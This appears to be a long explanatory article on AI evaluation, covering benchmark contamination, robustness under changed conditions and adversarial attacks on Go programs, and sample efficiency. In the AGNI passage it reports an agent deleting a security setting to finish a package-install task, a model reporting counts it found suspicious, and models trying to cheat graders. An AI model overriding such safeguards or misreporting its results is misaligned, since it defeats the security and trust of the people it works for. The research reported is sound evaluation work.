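ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Half of the private games are semi-private. ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models through companies' interfaces, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the other 55 for its competition and shares them with very few partners.

Even when test items are private, a system may have practiced on similar ones, and the items themselves may draw on public material. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes FrontierCode 2.0 as a private programming test whose 132 tasks involve real open-source projects. A model's training data may include those projects even if it doesn't include the tasks.

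Another defence is to use questions written after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, for example, continually collects new problems from programming competitions. The model can't have trained on these exact problems unless someone posted them earlier, but a competition problem from last week can still closely resemble hundreds of old ones. The protection also ends when the next model trains on newer data. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis replaced a 2024 mathematics competition in its index with the 2025 edition. It dropped the 2025 edition and LiveCodeBench in January 2026.

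ARC Prize concluded from its first two tests that private items should come from a different distribution than the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes private games with a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public set, so practice on the public games should help less. But the private games are also much harder, so a system may do worse on them because of difficulty rather than novelty. All the games also share a format, with a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and at most seven types of action, so a developer who knows the format can still generate games in it.

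The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. To check this, they asked whether a single program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. For example, if the separate solutions were 400 and 600 lines long, a shared program of 500 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar.

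This check catches little more than near copies. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to that game. If that solution is 600 lines, no 500-line program can solve both, and the pair passes however much the games have in common. In practice people rarely find the shortest program, so some pairs will fail, and a failure is a good reason to reject a game. Passing is weak evidence of novelty. The check also compares only ARC-AGI-3's own games, so it doesn't show whether a model has practised on something similar elsewhere.

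### Preparing for a task and preparing for a domain

ARC Prize distinguishes two forms of overfitting, by which it means preparation that raises a test score without a matching gain in general ability. In task-specific overfitting, developers prepare a system on the public games and then score it on the same games. To show that such a score is weak evidence of general ability, ARC Prize released software that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

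Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Developers might train a model on thousands of lookalike games, or write strategies for such games into the harness. The system may then do well on private games it has never seen, without having become better at anything else.

ARC Prize can easily deal with task-specific overfitting by keeping public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To limit domain-specific overfitting, it planned to give every model the same short prompt and report scores only for systems that nobody had specially prepared. But it cannot inspect a company's training data, so it has to rely on what companies disclose or on accidental signs such as Gemini's colour words.

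Preparation for a test is also hard to distinguish from general training. A company might train a model on many small games to help it explore unfamiliar software more effectively, and this could look just like training for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's description suggests telling them apart by checking whether the model has also improved in other domains.

### When Artificial Analysis made most of its index private

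Artificial Analysis had similar worries about tests of practical work. In September 2026, it announced that tests with private tasks or answers would rise from 40% to 45% of its Intelligence Index's weight, according to a copy of the post archived by the newsletter The Code. Version 5 raised the share to 60% on 28 October, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Artificial Analysis marks four of the nine tests as private, and these carry half the weight. The other 10% is probably CritPt v2, a physics test whose answers are submitted to an official server for grading.

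The main change in the rankings was that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, fell further behind. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights as promised. The best models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had 32.

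IT之家 concludes that the new version removed gains that developers had made by tuning their models to public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests as well as the privacy of the questions. According to its published version history, three added tests and the revised physics test make up half the weight of version 5. Artificial Analysis also dropped four older tests. A model could lose ground simply because it was worse at the new kinds of work.

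Individual results also fit the privacy explanation poorly. If open models had scored worse because the questions were secret, the gaps should have been widest on the private tests. The widest gaps IT之家 picks out are on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific computing. Artificial Analysis does not label either test as private. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and 34% on them, against best scores of 68% and 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, although Claude Opus 5.5 came first there too.

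A cleaner experiment would divide a set of new questions at random, publish half of them, and test later models on both halves. A model that did much better on the published half would probably have benefited from seeing it.

### A system that has practised on everything

If a system had practised on every type of puzzle people have devised, another puzzle of those types would be new only in its details, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that the system can learn.

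A well-schooled adult might seem to be in the same position. Much of schooling is practice on types of problem, and nobody concludes that a student who has worked through past papers can't learn. ARC Prize compares its ideal AI test-taker to a member of the public who walks into its testing centre for the first time. Its human testers had no instructions or training for the games, but they had a lifetime of other experience, and many had presumably played video games. They also got through about nine games in a typical 90-minute session, so they knew the format well by the last one.

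Newness is a matter of degree for people too, but an adult's practice is usually much further from the test than a system's. ARC's puzzles and games avoid language and school subjects, and rely on ideas about objects, shapes and movement that Chollet and colleagues say children typically acquire before the age of four. School gives an adult little direct help with them. A system, by contrast, can train on synthetic puzzles that closely resemble almost every test item. The fair human comparison would be an adult who had spent years doing nothing but ARC puzzles, and that person's score would not be much evidence of how quickly he learns either.

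ARC Prize holds that AI systems reason well only about subjects their training covered, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This seems overstated. A good doctor reasons better about symptoms than about contract law, largely because of what she knows. People may still need much less exposure to a subject than machines do to reason well about it, but that is a difference of degree, which a test would have to measure.

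Even a system that had practised on every existing type of puzzle would not have practised on the types people invent next. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a system can have had any amount of practice, as long as it can also do the tasks people invent afterwards. The most informative result is therefore a system's first score on a new task, before developers have had time to study it. ARC Prize released the first three ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, so when GPT-6 Astra took the test in September 2026, the private games may have been unseen, but the format had been public for more than a year.

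## Robustness: whether performance survives a change of conditions

Researchers have several ways to express how much performance a system loses when conditions change, and their choice sometimes affects which system looks more robust.

### Measuring the loss

The absolute drop is the ordinary score minus the score under the changed conditions. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute drop of 20 points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the ordinary score, which in this case is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A weaker model that falls from 30% to 15% has a smaller absolute drop, 15 points, but a larger relative drop, 50%.

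An average can hide a serious failure in a small group of cases. Suppose the parcel-sorting program from the previous section reads 98% of printed labels correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones, and 5% of labels are handwritten. Its overall accuracy is still about 96%. Worst-group accuracy is the score on whichever group the system handles worst, here 60%. Evaluators have to choose the groups beforehand, so the measure misses weaknesses in groups they didn't think to include.

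Effective robustness compares a model with others of similar ability. Better models usually score higher under changed conditions too, simply because they are better at the task. To allow for this, researchers plot the ordinary scores of many models against their scores under a shift and fit a line through the points. Then:

Effective robustness = actual score under the shift − score the line predicts

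If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 60% under a shift and one scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points. Another model might have 92% ordinary accuracy and score 72% under the shift, which is typical for models with that ordinary accuracy. Its effective robustness is zero, but it is still the better choice for use under the shift because its accuracy there is 4 points higher.

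In games, a score also depends on the opponent. Kejriwal and colleagues average each strategy's results against all the others under each new rule. They count a strategy as robust if these averages vary little and stay near its original score.

### Image recognition before 2025

The first large body of evidence came from image recognition. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and by the late 2010s the best programs did very well on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by damaging the test photographs in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at five levels of severity. Barbu and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet from new photographs of household objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side, and accuracy fell by roughly 40 to 45 percentage points. WILDS (Koh and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with shifts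 that occur in practice. In one, a program's accuracy at finding tumours in tissue slides fell from 93% to 70% when the slides came from a hospital that was not in its training data.

Recht and colleagues (2019) tested a much milder change in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. Later studies of many other shifts found a nearly linear relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. Most models that seemed more robust were therefore just more accurate in general, and researchers began using effective robustness to distinguish robustness from general accuracy.

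Larger pretrained models broke the pattern. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions on the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72% and the older network scored 33%. Fang and colleagues (2022) traced the gain mainly to CLIP's more varied training data. It is therefore hard to tell how much of CLIP's robustness came from an ability to handle unfamiliar images, because its 400 million training pictures probably included many of chairs lying on their sides.

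### Altered arithmetic problems

Language models raise the same difficulty, which researchers have tried to avoid by altering problems the models may have seen. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of them into templates and filling each template with new names and numbers 50 times, for a total of 5,000 variants. They tested 25 models and found consistently lower scores on the variants, which they took as a sign that the models were not really reasoning.

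Researchers also added irrelevant clauses to problems. In one, the task was to count the kiwis a man picked over three days. The problem included the detail that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. A single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

The result for changed names and numbers has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models, all with open weights, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. There were 100 original questions, and a model that gets 85 of them right could easily, by chance, have got anything from 78 to 92 on another hundred of the same kind. For the same reason, the lack of a significant drop in the other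 12 models doesn't prove that they had none.

Luck could lower the scores of many models at once, because all the models answered the same questions and any peculiarity of the variants would affect all of them. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they allowed for this, half of the remaining significant results disappeared. They also changed the wording and layout of the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, and under all four the drop stopped being significant for five of the eight models. Their study did not cover the irrelevant clauses, where the drops had been much larger.

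Running code does not necessarily make a model more robust. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the method that held up worst on GSM-Symbolic had the model write a short program for each problem and let a computer run it. If the model misreads the problem, the computer carries out the wrong calculation, whereas a model that reasons in words may still recover. The paper also suggests that the model gains little from writing a program because it now does grade-school arithmetic reliably without one.

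*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* uses the same 100 problems but applies seven families of changes, each at several strengths, which gives a curve for each model instead of a single drop. The stronger models mostly kept their scores when the format or wording changed. Their scores collapsed on questions they should have declined to answer, most sharply on those with an impossible premise. An example would be asking how many eggs are left after a cook uses 15 from a box of 12. Such questions partly change the rule, since every ordinary problem in the collection has a numerical answer and these don't.

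### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Counterfactual tasks change a rule and state the change explicitly. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) alters an assumption behind each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where the highest digit is 8. Someone who understands carrying can work this out from a description of base 9, but a program that has mostly memorized ordinary sums will tend to give 62.

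GPT-4 and the other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the new conditions, so misunderstanding the instructions could not explain all the drop in performance. The models had learned something more general than a list of answers, but their skill depended heavily on the usual conditions.

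These tests tell the model what has changed. At work, a person often has to find that out from something going wrong.

### AGNI: when a strategy that worked stops working

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. Its method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), alters the computer so that a previously successful strategy fails but the goal can still be reached. The agent gets the same instructions as before, with no mention of the change.

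To create the alterations, GPT-5.5 first attempts each ordinary task eight times, and the method keeps the tasks that it solves at least once. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the agent's assumptions about what it would find on the computer, which tools and permissions it would have, and how the computer would respond. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions, makes them, and writes a new solution for each.

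An altered task goes into the test only if the new solution works, the original one fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts. GPT-5.5 also reads these attempts to check that the successful ones dealt with the change. If GPT-5.5 tried to cheat the grading program in any attempt, the task is discarded.

In one task, the agent must count the lines marked ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. In the altered version, the files store the same text in an encoding that puts an extra byte between letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini identified its zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the right numbers. In another, GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, also identified the zeros as suspicious, but after repeating the search it reported them anyway.

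Singh and colleagues ran seven models on 345 pairs of ordinary and altered tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each. On tasks from Endless Terminals, the average success rate was 84.1% before the changes and 53.4% after them. It fell by 26 points on TB-Lite, to 37.6%, and by 16.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2, to 39.8%. On Endless Terminals, the individual models scored as follows:

| Model | Ordinary tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
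|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 34 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 63 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 51 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 63 |

Similar losses in percentage points can be very different proportions of the models' original successes. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.7 points and Kimi-2.6 lost 12.4. GPT-OSS-120B had started at only 28.0%, so it lost more than half of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth.

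Singh and colleagues conclude that competence on the ordinary tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the ordinary tasks but trailed it by 12 on the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed order. The conclusion is right for models of similar ability, but across all seven models, scores on the two sets of tasks have a correlation of about 0.92, and the four best models on the ordinary tasks were also the four best on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 12 points higher on the altered tasks than a line fitted to the seven results predicts, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 15 lower, though seven models are too few to place such a line with any confidence.

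### Recognizing, diagnosing and revising

To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of their attempts. An agent counts as recognizing the change when it treats a result as unexpected, as diagnosing it when it identifies the cause well enough to act on it, and as revising its strategy when a different method gets past the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it changed its strategy after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time when it got past the obstacle without a diagnosis. Because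 GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts as well as those of the other models, small differences between models are somewhat suspect, but the differences in diagnosis, strategy revision and repeated failures are large.

Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. The remaining loss came from difficulty acting on that information, since the agents no longer had to discover the change themselves. More reasoning between commands helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's score on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

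Ordinary training on terminal tasks raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on unaltered tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones, so the gap grew. When half of the training tasks were altered, its score on new altered tasks reached 27.6%, or 29.5% if it was trained on both versions of each task. All of these tasks came from Endless Terminals. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, the same training raised the score only from 2.7% to between 4% and 5%. Much of the improvement may therefore have been specific to one kind of task, which the previous section called domain-specific overfitting.

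The size of the drops is a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in everyday use, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the old strategy. It also gives credit for some adaptations that an employer might not want. In one task, the agent must repair the program that installs Python packages, and a setting on the altered computer stops this program from searching for packages online. The successful agent deleted the setting. A company might have added such a setting for security, in which case it would be better to stop and ask. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while breaking rules it ought to follow.

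### Go programs and an opponent looking for weaknesses

AGNI reports averages over a set of changes. Worst-case robustness concerns how badly a system does when someone searches for the change that hurts it most. The Go program KataGo has been the best-studied example since Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The most successful attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group while the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. According to *ResTNet* (2024), which proposes a defence, people recognize these circular patterns easily.

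The attack could succeed even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions for each move. Other programs have the same weakness. One of Wang's co-authors, playing by hand, beat several superhuman programs, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five besides KataGo that the attack works on, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536, as *Beyond the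 Board* reports. The developers then added positions from this attack to the training. Another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defences. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to resist the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat it again. The final program could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against it when the program searched 512 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

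They also suggested that the network's design might be at fault. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which could make it poor at judging a shape that runs across much of the board. They trained a Go program on a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly, and it also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that plays this way, so it can learn a method of judging groups that works in nearly every game but fails completely on rings.

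The defences made attacks harder to find and less reliable, but each protected mainly against the attacks in its training. To people, the new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones and were about as easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently not learned the general idea from its many examples.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success. A month later the former world champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing like an idiot, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) relays the claim but describes no test games. The claim fits the earlier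 experiments but is weak evidence about the newest versions of KataGo.

### People under the same conditions

People also make mistakes in unusual conditions, so a drop in a machine's score shows that it is less robust than people only if people's scores drop less under the same change. Few of these studies made this comparison.

Some of the image studies also tested people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These people were equally accurate on the original test and on the new one that Recht and colleagues had collected, whereas every model did worse on the new one. This is good evidence that the new photographs weren't just harder. But when Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared people with newer models on distorted and stylized pictures, the best models did better than people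 on most of the sets. The comparison is limited because people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, but it does show that people don't have an advantage under every kind of shift.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, for example, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. When they made the task counterfactual by shuffling the alphabet, people's scores stayed high and the models' scores fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were failing at counting positions in the new alphabet, not at seeing the analogy, and showed that GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could run code. If they are right, the weakness of these models, all of which are now old, was real but narrower than it had seemed.

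In Go, the comparison with people rests mostly on expert judgement. Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and they count a blunder against KataGo only if a person would not have made it. Unusual moves can also unsettle strong players. In the first game of Shin's match against KataGo, the program placed an early stone where people rarely would. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said this one move made a month of preparation useless. Shin lost that game and won the next two.

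Neither GSM-Symbolic nor AGNI compared its models with people. Experienced system administrators would probably lose time on AGNI's altered computers, and some would fail to finish within the 32 turns the agents had. AGNI's results can show that models rely on unstated assumptions and differ widely in how well they recover, but they can't show that models recover worse than people until administrators attempt the same tasks.

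## Sample efficiency: how much experience learning takes

A system that fails when conditions change may still be able to relearn the task. How useful that is depends on its sample efficiency, which is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. Comparisons between machines and people can differ by a factor of thousands, depending on which experience researchers count.

### Learning curves

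A learning curve plots skill against experience. Researchers often summarize it by the number of samples a learner needs to reach a chosen threshold, or by the area under the curve, which gives the learner's average skill over the whole period. If s(n) is the skill after n examples:

Samples to threshold τ = the smallest n for which s(n) ≥ τ

Average area up to N examples = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)] ÷ N

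Suppose learner A reaches 80% accuracy after 5 examples and stops improving, while learner B needs 500 examples and reaches 99%. As with Chen's two students, the ranking depends on the accuracy threshold. A is far more efficient at 80%, but B ranks higher at 90% because A never reaches that accuracy.

The ranking by area can also reverse depending on how many examples are counted. Suppose both learners start at zero and improve steadily until they level off. Over the first 500 examples, A averages about 80% and B about 50%. Over 2,000 examples, A still averages about 80%, but B averages 87%. Their averages are equal at about 1,300 examples.

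*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares both kinds of measure on language models. Estimates of how much text a model needed depended heavily on the training step chosen as the cutoff, while a measure based on the area was steadier. As A and B show, the area still depends on how long the curve runs. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes a simpler ratio for video games, the score divided by the number of frames played. This favours learners that stop early. A would get 16 points per example, while a learner that stopped after one example with a score of 20% would get 20.

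Real learning curves also cross. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of teaching language models a task. Putting three examples in the model's input worked as well as updating its weights on 5,000. With more data, updating the weights kept helping. Adding examples to the input helped only up to a point and then lowered accuracy, which fell sharply beyond 900 examples.

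### Three accounts of experience

A learner's experience can include examples of the new task, a great deal of prior experience, and interactions, which are the actions it takes in an environment and the results it observes. For a language model, the prior experience is its pretraining data. A child learning a card game already has several years of experience, hears the rules with an example or two, and then plays some hands.

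Large language models look very efficient at learning from new examples, but very inefficient once their pretraining is counted. Given three customer complaints, each with the department that should handle it, a model will usually sort the next one sensibly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children meet fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while modern language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A model trained on 10 trillion words would have seen 100,000 times as many.

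How efficiently a model learns from new examples also seems to depend on its pretraining. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) examined whether they could use prompts alone, with no task-specific training, to test models trained on at most 100 million words. They concluded that this was too little text for reliable in-context learning, which is learning from examples or instructions in the input. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that in-context learning requires formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

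### Learning from one example or one book

Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, tests learning from a single example. According to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), it covers 50 alphabets, including Greek and *Futurama*'s invented Alienese, with 20 drawings of each character by different people. A system first trains on 30 of the alphabets. In the test, as *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, the system sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. It does this 400 times, and guessing would get 5% right.

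In the original 2015 experiment, people chose wrongly about 4.5% of the time. The researchers' own program, which represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes, was wrong 3.3% of the time. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed three years of attempts by others. They welcomed the progress on this task but objected that researchers had made it easier, for example by mixing characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) later reported better-than-human accuracy on the harder version without artificially enlarging the training set, which largely settled the matching task. But Lake and colleagues had set five tasks, including drawing new examples and dividing characters into parts, and wanted one model that could do them all.

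Learning to translate from a grammar book is a richer test. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested language models and one person on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They all worked from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. The benchmark scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters match a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole grammar in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

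The model and the person therefore needed similar amounts of new material, though the model had read far more beforehand. How much grammar the models learned from the book is less clear. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) found that the book's translated example sentences helped more than its explanations of grammar. The models may have translated new sentences by matching them to similar ones they had just read, without learning the language's rules from the explanations.

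### Learning by playing

For years, the usual test of learning from interaction was a set of old Atari video games. DeepMind's program DQN learned to play them in 2015. It needed 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). The human testers it was compared with had two hours to learn each game.

The Atari 100k test gives machines about the same time as those people. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts at 1.85 hours of real-time play. Its score in each game is:

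Human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human tester scores 1. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that two programs had reached 1 on an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. One of them did about as well after two hours of play as DQN had after 256 hours. No program had matched people on all 26 games without far more practice. The program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human benchmark on a full set of 57 games, but it needed 390 million frames for each, or about 75 days of play.

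More recent work has also tried to reduce the computation. The 2025 system, EMERALD, scores about as well as two earlier programs but trains faster. It needed 17 hours on one graphics card to learn the game Breakout from under two hours of play, while the others needed 27 and 75. The test's rules don't limit this computation. They also allow some experience to go uncounted, since *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that some methods let the agent explore before the 100,000 actions begin.

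People bring a lifetime of experience to an Atari game and can recognise a ladder or a skull. In *Reason to Play*, Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage when they compared eight language models with 32 adults on 12 unfamiliar grid games. People saw only meaningless coloured shapes, and the models got the same information as text. The models took about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest, at a distance of 0.28 from the human distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. A modern version of DQN was at 3.07 because it needed far more practice.

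The comparison somewhat favors the models. The models' instructions described how grid games generally work and gave hints for finding the rules. Counting steps to a first win also excludes levels that a learner never wins, and people solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the best model in the main results. After a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some models kept repeating their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

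Earlier models did much worse. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, but language models acting without extra machinery never solved more than one level of any game. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), eight people and three models, including GPT-4o, played word games repeatedly, and the people improved faster and more steadily. The games and instructions differed between these studies, so the results can't show exactly how much the models have improved.

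### Training on as much text as a child meets

Researchers started the BabyLM contest in 2023 to see how well a model can learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. Warstadt and colleagues estimated this at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded it up to a limit of 100 million. A harder track allows only 10 million. A little over half of the first training collection came from speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest included children's books and Wikipedia.

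Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The first winners scored higher overall on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. By 2025, some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on grammar, though all of them scored below people on a set of language-understanding tasks. In the 100-million-word track that year, no new entry beat the overall average of the organizers' version of the previous winner.

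Small models have had more trouble with knowledge of the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of basic facts about people and objects, was 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. About as many words as a child encounters thus seem to be enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar, but much of what people expect from a language model, including learning from examples in its input, has so far required far more text.

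Even these models get more exposure to their text than a child would. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that most of them are trained on their text between 3 and 10 times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words, which the organizers now set as the limit. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) accept in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that children may keep learning from memories of what they heard, but consider hundreds of repetitions implausible.

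The training text also differs from what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech to children. They conclude that more realistic data has mixed effects on performance, which they think suggests that children and language models learn in importantly different ways.

However, a child can see what people are talking about and ask questions, while most BabyLM models are trained only on text. The contest has allowed training on images, but no entry that used them has beaten the organizers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues say the supplied image data may be part of the reason, so the results are weak evidence that sight doesn't help.

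### Getting more from the same text

AI companies have a commercial reason to want models that need less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. The paper examines how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing power.

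With standard methods, models that were too large or were trained on the same text too many times began to overfit, fitting the training text more closely but predicting new text less well. Kim and colleagues reduced this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average predicts new text better than one large model does. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the performance they extrapolate for infinitely many models of infinite size.

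They also trained a pretrained model further on mathematics, and by combining several models they got better results from 4 billion tokens than ordinary training got from 73 billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead hides random parts of the input during training, which uses more computation but helps the model learn more from the same text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt whether averaging several models is the best use of computing power, and it criticises earlier recommendations for using the same training settings for models of every size.

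These gains are large by engineering standards but small next to the difference between models and children. If a fivefold saving carried over to full-sized models, it would reduce a ratio of 10,000 to 2,000.

### Whether pretraining should count against a model

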